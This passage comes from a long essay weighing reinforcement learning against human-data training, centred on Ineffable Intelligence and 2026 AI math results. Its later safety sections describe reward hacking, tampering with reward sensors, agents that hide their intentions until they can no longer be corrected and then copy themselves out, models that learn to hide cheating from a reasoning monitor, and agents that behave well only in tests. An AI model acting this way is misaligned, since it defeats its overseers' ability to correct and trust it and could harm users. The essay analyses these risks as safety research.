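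Two other parts of the formula keep the model from changing too fast. The first limits how much the model can gain from one batch of answers. If the limit is 20%, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain until the model has written new answers. The second is a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. AlphaStar's similar penalty always pulled the agent back towards human play. DeepSeek replaced its reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so over 10,400 steps the model could move far from the version first trained on human text.

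The model wrote about 5.3 million answers in that time. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model also began writing much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

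Pretraining gave the model enough early successes to learn from. If it had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, 93% of its groups of 16 answers would contain at least one right answer. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, about one group in 625 would. DeepMind solved this exploration problem for AlphaStar with human games, and DeepSeek solved it with human text.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of more natural reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. This gives a little support to Silver and Sutton's view that human language is not the most efficient way to think, though any extra reward could make a model less accurate.

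### New ability or better odds?

Some researchers doubt that this kind of training teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mainly makes a model more reliable at what its *base model*, the version before this training, could already do. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

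Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance to 90% on the first but lowers it to 0% on the second. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while success within 256 attempts fell.

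Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. The coding results looked the same, and programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

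Training a model to copy solutions from a stronger model, called *distillation*, did let it solve problems its base model could not. So the smaller models were capable of learning more than they had through reinforcement learning.

This study is the best evidence for the kind of ceiling Silver's backers describe, but it does little to support Ineffable's approach. Yue and colleagues think the likely causes include poor exploration and too little interaction with an environment. An agent that starts without human data would explore much worse at first. Ineffable does intend to provide far more interaction, which would help if too little interaction is the main cause.

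The study also covered only open models, trained on fairly standard problems, and it leaves open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model past its base. Raising the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 slightly improved the trained model's results over many attempts, but it still fell behind the base model. The paper also points out that typing at random would eventually produce any correct answer, so pass@k is meaningful only for a practical number of attempts.

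That qualification matters most for long problems. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the figure to 99%, the model will succeed about once in seven or eight attempts. So even if Yue and colleagues are right that training only improves reliability, a trained model could still prove things that its base model in practice never would.

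*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposing view in its title, which continues "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum is a planned order of tasks, usually from easy to hard, and it could help a model learn from problems it almost never solves at first. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and an easier version once in 20. Groups of 16 answers to the hard problem would almost never contain a success, so the model could not learn from it directly. If practice on the easier version raised its chance on the hard one to 1 in 100, about 15% of the groups would contain a success. This works only if what the model learns on the easier version carries over to the hard one. AlphaProof's extra training on variants of a single Olympiad problem relied on the same idea.

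### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026) that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions". On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single AI agent had produced almost every result from a single prompt.

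OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on about 9% of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. When OpenAI released the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI soon withdrew three results and repaired 14 others, which Leech et al. consider normal for research at this level. They estimate that the computing for a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was between $0.4 million and $4 million.

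One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the relevant zeros lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region along the strip's edges. OpenAI's model proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side.

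This means the number of primes below x differs from the usual prediction by at most roughly x to the power of 7/8. For x = 10²⁴ that is 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² if the full Riemann hypothesis holds. The mathematician Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, thought nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the hypothesis itself. The full proof came six weeks later. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with the company's internal Claude models.

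Another paper settles whether any algorithm can tell if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had answered the same question for whole numbers in 1970. The new proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other results from the same release. Some of the model's discoveries therefore already build on others, which is much closer to what Silver wants than a single proof.

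Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a computer can try many candidates and needs only one to succeed. djbinder calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and thinks the closest precedent for mathematicians' shock may be what professional Go players went through after AlphaGo.

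### Did the models go beyond human knowledge?

The theorems are new, but mathematicians describe the ideas behind them differently. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called the zeta function result something he had thought "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised his own work in two of the solutions. They used his favourite technique, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, which he had used in a recent paper with Sabine Braun. Sauer thought the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions "deeply creative".

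This looks like large-scale recombination of existing methods. Leech and colleagues consider even the zeta function proof's methods fairly unoriginal, because its text describes it as combining two existing techniques. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, more generously writes of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 results. Sauer had known the technique for years without seeing that it would solve those problems. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing methods, so recombination does not set the model apart.

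If OpenAI's model is an agent whose training centres on human data, Silver and Sutton were wrong about the limits of such agents. Silver could reply that the model's ability now comes mainly from reinforcement learning rather than human text, so their claim doesn't cover it. But the claim would then no longer apply to the models that Ineffable has to compete with.

Silver has better evidence when he insists on trial and error, because no developer has produced results like these with pretraining alone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is a fair account of how one of Silver's strongest competitors works. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because a proof is easier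 to check than to find. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. An LLM that made equally important discoveries in a laboratory science, where every check takes an experiment, would be stronger evidence against the ceiling.

The models also worked on questions that people had thought worth asking. People supplied the 4,000 problems for OpenAI's model and the problems for AlphaProof, but a superlearner would have no such list. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that choosing questions is now a central part of a mathematician's job. Most true theorems have no direct use, so in Braverman's view their importance comes from the value people give them. A machine can help to explore and evaluate questions, but it cannot decide what matters to people.

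### Progress in pretraining

Silver and Sutton gave no measurements for their claim that progress from human data was slowing, but OpenAI published some in November 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data.

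OpenAI measured how well its base models predict a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The measure, *log-perplexity*, is the average of the negative logarithm introduced earlier, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%. Over 100 tokens, the later model gives the real text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

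METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity figures for 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and one year at the second.

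Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation of the title. That is true of 2026, but the data from earlier years fit Silver's view better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in pretraining had slowed when Silver and Sutton wrote their essay, and it sped up again with GPT-5.3.

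Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the fall was so rapid. A LessWrong commenter called gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied all the research from that period at once. If so, the fall is partly catching up and may not last. The measurement is also imperfect, because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4. Mowshowitz thinks these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the overall shape. Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published in December, also shows steady improvement.

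Even if the improvement is real and lasting, it does not show that human text is still plentiful. A company can improve predictions by using a better network, a better training algorithm or more computing power on the same text, or by training on text that other models have written. Silver and Sutton may be right that the useful human data is nearly gone, but progress in pretraining could continue after it runs out, contrary to what they expect.

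### How much reinforcement learning contributed

Pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the finished models became much more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the switch to models that reason before they answer. That progress is the best evidence in this record for Silver's belief in reinforcement learning.

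A second estimate comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction, including reinforcement learning but also other later training and using more computing power to answer each question. Ivanov does not know whether the figure holds for the leading closed models.

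Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and train models to reason at length. Because these changes came within a few months of each other, their effects are hard to separate. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps each company's progress sped up when it adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale.

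One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on the WeirdML V2 coding tasks, showed no acceleration. In these tasks, a model gets only five chances to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such tasks. If so, models improved most on the kinds of tasks they were trained on, which fits Sutton's complaint about the lack of transfer.

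Better prediction and better reasoning are also partly separate skills. Log-perplexity improved suddenly in 2026, but broad measures of capability have not shown a matching jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesize, to explain this gap, that models differ in how well they use a long output. The hypothesis is plausible because log-perplexity measures one prediction at a time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning to spend thousands of tokens on a hard problem.

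### What the companies have not published

DeepSeek described its method in enough detail for others to copy it, but the companies behind the discoveries of 2026 have not done the same. OpenAI released its prompts and shortened summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. It has not explained how it trained the model. The zeta function result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

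Outsiders therefore don't know how much of the computing power went into reinforcement learning, which problems the model practised on, or whether its rewards came from a proof checker, known answers or another model's judgement. They also don't know how much of the pretraining text was written by people. If the model learned mostly by proving millions of theorems and having a program check the proofs, it resembles a larger AlphaProof, and Silver could credit much of its success to his approach. If its ability comes mostly from better pretraining, as Pachocki's essay implies, the results are stronger evidence against his view.

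OpenAI could narrow this down by giving the base model the same 4,000 problems and a few thousand attempts at each. If the base model solved many of the 372, Yue and colleagues' account would hold even for the strongest models, and the discoveries would come more from human text than from reinforcement learning. If it solved almost none, reinforcement learning would have added something the base model could not reach in practice. Neither result would show how a model trained without human text would have done. Testing that would require training one from random weights with a similar amount of computing power, and no company has published such an attempt.

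## Whether an agent trained only on reward can be made safe

An LLM picks up knowledge from human text, along with familiar ways of speaking, reasoning and treating people, which its developers then refine. Ineffable Intelligence plans to do without that text, so its agent's good behaviour would have to come from the reward and the environment. Silver has sketched how this might work, but nobody has tried his idea on a powerful agent.

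### What the company and its investors have said

The announcements by Ineffable's main investors don't mention a safety policy, a safety team or any limit on what the company will build. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) comes closest, with a short section headed "Building this, safely". It argues that the technology's course depends on who builds it, and that Silver has thought carefully about the consequences of his work. Index Ventures praises his integrity and quotes him as saying the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". These are judgements of character by firms that had just invested in him. They may be correct, but outsiders can't learn from them what Ineffable would do if an agent behaved badly, or who could make the company stop.

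Neither Huang and Lin nor Sriramagiri and colleagues discuss safety. The British government's AI Security Institute tests other developers' models, so the government could have made testing a condition of its investment, but Sovereign AI mentions no such condition.

Kahn gives the responsibilities of all six cofounders, and none of them is safety, though more junior staff at Ineffable may work on it. According to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, partners from Sequoia and Lightspeed sit on the board. If so, Silver is not the only director, but the others represent investors who want a return.

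Silver has made one firm public commitment, which is to give away everything he earns from his Ineffable shares. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reports that he will do this through Founders Pledge, an organisation that helps entrepreneurs donate to charity. It describes the pledge as the biggest in the organisation's history and likely to reach "multiple billions". Even $2 billion would be 39% of the company at the April valuation, so either Silver owns at least that much or the estimate assumes that the price will rise.

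The pledge weakens one of Silver's motives for releasing a dangerous agent early, because he would not get richer by doing so, but it doesn't change his investors' motives. Money may not be his main temptation, since he left a senior job at DeepMind to pursue superintelligence.

### The safety proposals in "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton accept that their approach "will increase certain safety risks", though they also expect some safety benefits. People have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts alone for months, and a system that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

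Silver and Sutton think an agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes. It could work around broken hardware or adjust to a pandemic, while a fixed system might carry on as before. More importantly, they think it could recognise that its behaviour was worrying or upsetting people, and change it.

They also think developers could correct a bad reward gradually. Some invented numbers for their health agent show how. Suppose its daily reward for the goal "improve my fitness" is

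R = 0.5 × (70 − resting heart rate) + 1 × (hours of sleep) + 1 × (thousands of steps)

and the agent is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Resting heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 64 | 8 hours | 8,000 | 3 + 8 + 8 = 19 |
| Hard exercise | 60 | 6 hours | 16,000 | 5 + 6 + 16 = 27 |

The agent recommends hard exercise, the user reports feeling exhausted, and that feedback changes the reward. If the weight on sleep rises to 4 and the weight on steps falls to 0.25, moderate exercise scores 37 and hard exercise 33, so the agent recommends moderate exercise instead. Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*, because an outer learning process adjusts the reward the agent is trying to raise.

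They apply the same idea to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up all of Earth's resources. In their version, signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened. They compare this to people adjusting the goals they set for each other. They concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment", meaning that the agent's goals might still differ from what people want.

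The last benefit they name is that real-world experiments take time. Even if an AI designs a drug, patients still have to try it, and this "may provide a natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. That would work in medicine, but it would hardly slow an agent that learns in simulation, as The Next Web says Ineffable plans to do. AlphaGo Zero played more than 12 years' worth of games in three days. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, argues in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for humans to control. If he is right, the need for real-world experiments might not slow an agent until after the dangerous part of its training.

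### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents rather than LLMs, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely route to very powerful AI. But he argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) that their safety plan would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die.

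Byrnes first points out that if the reward counts steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, a machine for mixing cans of paint. Suppose the shaker registers 200,000 steps a day. With eight hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 70, the revised reward is 0 + 32 + 50 = 82, more than twice the score for moderate exercise.

The developers could stop counting steps above 10,000, which would cut the shaker's score to 34.5. But the agent could also drug the user, since sixteen hours of sleep and no steps would score 64 under the revised reward, compared with 16 under the original. In this example, drugging the user became worthwhile because of the correction that made the advice kinder. Byrnes thinks developers would never finish patching a reward this way, because a capable agent would keep finding new loopholes.

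Silver and Sutton would answer that a drugged user is unhappy, so the outer process would change the reward again. Byrnes replies that satisfaction is also a measurement, so the agent could score well by threatening the user into giving good ratings or by altering whatever records them. In his reading, the outer process chooses among perhaps 100 signals and their weights, a "100-dimensional snake pit" in which every available combination would reward some dangerous behaviour.

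Developers deal with such faults today by watching an agent, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work well for years and then fail suddenly, once an agent can plan around its developers. An agent that expects a correction will treat it as an obstacle, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. The agent could hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself to other computers.

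The health example shows why the agent might wait to cheat. Over 1,000 days, the moderate plan earns 37,000 points. If the agent uses the paint shaker at once and the developers correct it after ten days, it earns 37,450. But if it behaves well for 500 days, until nobody can correct it, and then cheats for the other 500, it earns 59,500. Even if a failed attempt would get the agent shut down on day 500, waiting still earns more on average than never cheating if the attempt has more than about a 45% chance of success. Better security lowers the chance of success, but the developers would have to keep it low as the agent became more capable.

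A reward that covers only the near future would weaken the incentive. With a discount of 0.99 per day, a reward 500 days away is worth less than 1% of the same reward today. But the agent would have little reason to plan a five-year Spanish course, and Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over years. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers have studied MONA, a training method that discourages long-term strategies people don't understand. He finds MONA too limiting and thinks general intelligence probably needs long-term goals, but he regards that need as bad news.

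Byrnes also doesn't expect the agent to become kind by observing people. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it doesn't start to care whether the man gets any. Byrnes thinks most people care about others because of innate social drives, which the proposed reward lacks. A similar reward for an AI may be possible, but nobody knows how the brain produces those drives, and he is still working on that question.

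Byrnes is right that the essay does not explain how to protect the user's feedback from the agent. Bi-level optimisation relies on honest feedback, so it can't also ensure that the feedback is honest. But he is too confident when he says that a nice-seeming agent of this kind is almost certainly pretending. The agent would have to be capable of deceiving people for a long time and want what the reward literally measures, and no existing system shows what a superlearner would want.

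### Replies from Silver and Sutton

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within days, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether fear of AI reflects the machines themselves or human suspicion of outsiders, and said of the machines, "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes objects that Sutton predicts what future agents will be able to do and should reason about their motives in the same way. The objection is fair, since the essay does this when it promises safety benefits.

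Silver made his fullest public comments about this question on the DeepMind podcast in April 2025, though not in reply to Byrnes. He imagined a system whose overall goal was human well-being and which would change course as soon as its paperclip production began to distress people. He also said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers," and called for an enormous amount of research. His comments leave open how anyone would write a reward that represents "human well-being".

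Byrnes accuses both men of "not actually trying" to solve the problem. That seems harsh, since Silver has publicly supported treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and the essay thanks Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, for comments. Still, Silver now runs a company that intends to build such an agent, so he has more reason to publish a detailed plan.

### A badly specified reward and a wrongly learned goal

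In the paint shaker example, the reward is at fault, because the agent is rewarded for something nobody wanted. Researchers call this *reward misspecification*, and the agent's behaviour *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe how OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the game's score, expecting this to make it race well. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it circled, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

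An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its ability but applied it to the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made the failure less common.

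The two problems need different remedies. OpenAI could have fixed the boat race by rewarding progress around the course. CoinRun's reward was already correct, so changing it would not have helped, but training on more varied levels did. Silver and Sutton's plan to let users adjust the reward is aimed at the first problem, a faulty reward. A user who adjusts the reward cannot tell which of several goals the agent has learned while they all lead to the same behaviour.

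Continual learning should help with the second problem. An agent that went on training after the coin moved would stop earning rewards for running right and would probably correct itself. In the comments on his post, Byrnes accepts that most unfamiliar situations become familiar once an agent has experienced them. The exceptions are situations the agent deliberately avoids and actions that nobody can undo. For example, a penalty would come too late if the agent had already copied itself to computers its developers don't control.

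Byrnes also gives a human example of a learned goal overriding reward. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they expect to become addicted, even though the brain would reward them for taking it. Some people with an alcohol addiction take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, to change their own reward to suit their current goals. This is admirable in a person, but a developer would have trouble predicting an agent that did the same.

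### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne examine a related danger in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two explanations fit the agent's experience equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera reads.

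The agent can test which explanation is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it normally gets a reward of 0.6 a day, considers the two explanations equally likely and has 1,000 days left. If the camera explanation is true, the paper raises its reward by 0.4 a day. The expected gain from the test is therefore about 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200. If the camera explanation is false, the agent loses at most one day's reward of 0.6.

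Once the agent knows the paper works, it gains by making sure nobody removes it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would keep using resources to make its reward a little more secure, and that this could bring it into fatal conflict with people who need those resources. Their conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent plans rationally, has no strong built-in preference for the box explanation and can defeat human opposition.

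A commenter on Byrnes's post questioned whether reinforcement learning would give an agent an explicit aim of maximising reward. It might instead produce only habits and aversions that earned reward in the past, and such an agent might never think of covering the camera. Byrnes answers that this makes little difference to his argument, because habits learned from a reward that doesn't encourage care for people could be just as dangerous as a deliberate plan.

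Silver's game-playing systems could not tamper with their rewards. AlphaZero received its reward from software that applied the rules of the game, and no chess move could change that software. The grounded rewards that he and Sutton propose would free an agent from the limits of an expert's opinion, but they would come from heart monitors, exams and bank accounts, which the agent could alter through its actions in the world.

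### What an agent loses without human text

Developers can read much of an LLM's reasoning because it learned to reason in human language. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A second model caught much more cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions, since the reasoning often included the plan to cheat. But when the researchers trained the first model not to write such plans, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

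Readable reasoning is useful but fragile, and an agent trained without human data would not have it. Huang and Lin present "non-human strategies for reasoning" as an attraction of Ineffable's approach. If the superlearner finds such strategies, its developers will have to study the numbers inside its network to work out how it is reasoning.

There may be some hope of making such an agent safe. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. This makes sense because people and AlphaZero were solving the same problem. An agent is less likely to learn a concept such as consent this way, unless its reward depends on the consent of others in its environment.

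An LLM also understands instructions. A user can tell it not to frighten anyone, and it has learned from millions of examples what that means. A superlearner would first have to learn the language, and understanding the instruction still wouldn't give it a reason to obey. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) predicts that reward hacking will return as a serious problem because developers write the rewards for such agents in code rather than natural language. Developers could avoid this by having an LLM judge the agent's behaviour, but that would bring human data into the reward, and the agent might learn to fool the judge. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score its model's answers because of the risk that the model would learn to fool it.

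The biggest loss from training an agent only on reward may be that it doesn't learn to imitate human norms. A pretrained model copies human behaviour without needing any reward for it. For this reason, Byrnes considers the apparent niceness of LLMs some real evidence that they are safe, though he expects that evidence to weaken as developers add more reinforcement learning. The leading models of 2026 have had much more of it than those he was describing.

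### Language models exploit their rewards too

Training on human text has not solved these problems for other AI developers either. In the comments on his post, Byrnes tentatively predicted that AI companies would fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model "in the very near future without any new ideas". Eighteen months later, reward hacking was still a problem. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that fixing reward hacks and building better graders (the programs or models that score a system's work) would help for the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

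Christiano's view is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but NanoProof, which also started from human data, produced 12 invalid proofs that are a small concrete example from 2026. The network was only searching for anything that passed the check, presumably with no intention of cheating.

Human data therefore gives LLM developers a better starting point but doesn't solve the problem. If their models need more and more reinforcement learning to improve, the developers will face more of the difficulties Byrnes describes. Ineffable would face them from the beginning, without readable reasoning or learned norms to rely on.

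### What an agent might gain

An agent that never reads human text cannot copy the prejudice, cruelty and bad arguments in it. Silver and Sutton say a model can inherit "flawed assumptions or inherent biases" from human reasoning. An agent trained without human text would also start out knowing nothing about people, including how to manipulate them.

An agent trained only on reward might eventually learn to deceive. *Reward is enough* describes a squirrel that has to mislead its rivals and a pebble collector that might learn to persuade people. If Silver and his coauthors are right that reward is enough to produce intelligence, it should also be enough to produce deception wherever deception increases reward. Ineffable could make its environments harder by having agents compete, which would also give them many chances to practice deception.

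Testing in simulation is a more promising advantage. Developers could put the reward sensor where the agent can reach it, add simulated people who can switch the agent off, and watch what it does. They could repeat the test with small changes, and start again after a failure that would be disastrous in the real world. They could also train the agent without access to the internet or any information about its developers, which is impossible with an LLM whose training data already includes both.

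Even if an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be only 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time in similar conditions. An agent making 10,000 decisions a day could therefore fail up to 30 times a day. The estimate is also worthless if the agent can tell a test from the real world and behaves well only in tests. An agent trained in simulation might detect the difference as soon as it was deployed, because real sensors are noisy and real people are hard to simulate.

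FutureSearch predicts that Ineffable will publish its first result around February 2028, most likely on games or simulated environments. If the reward comes from software that the agent cannot alter, even a brilliant result would be little evidence of whether the agent would tamper with a real sensor. Ineffable could learn more by giving an agent the chance to tamper with its reward, and could then publish what the agent did.
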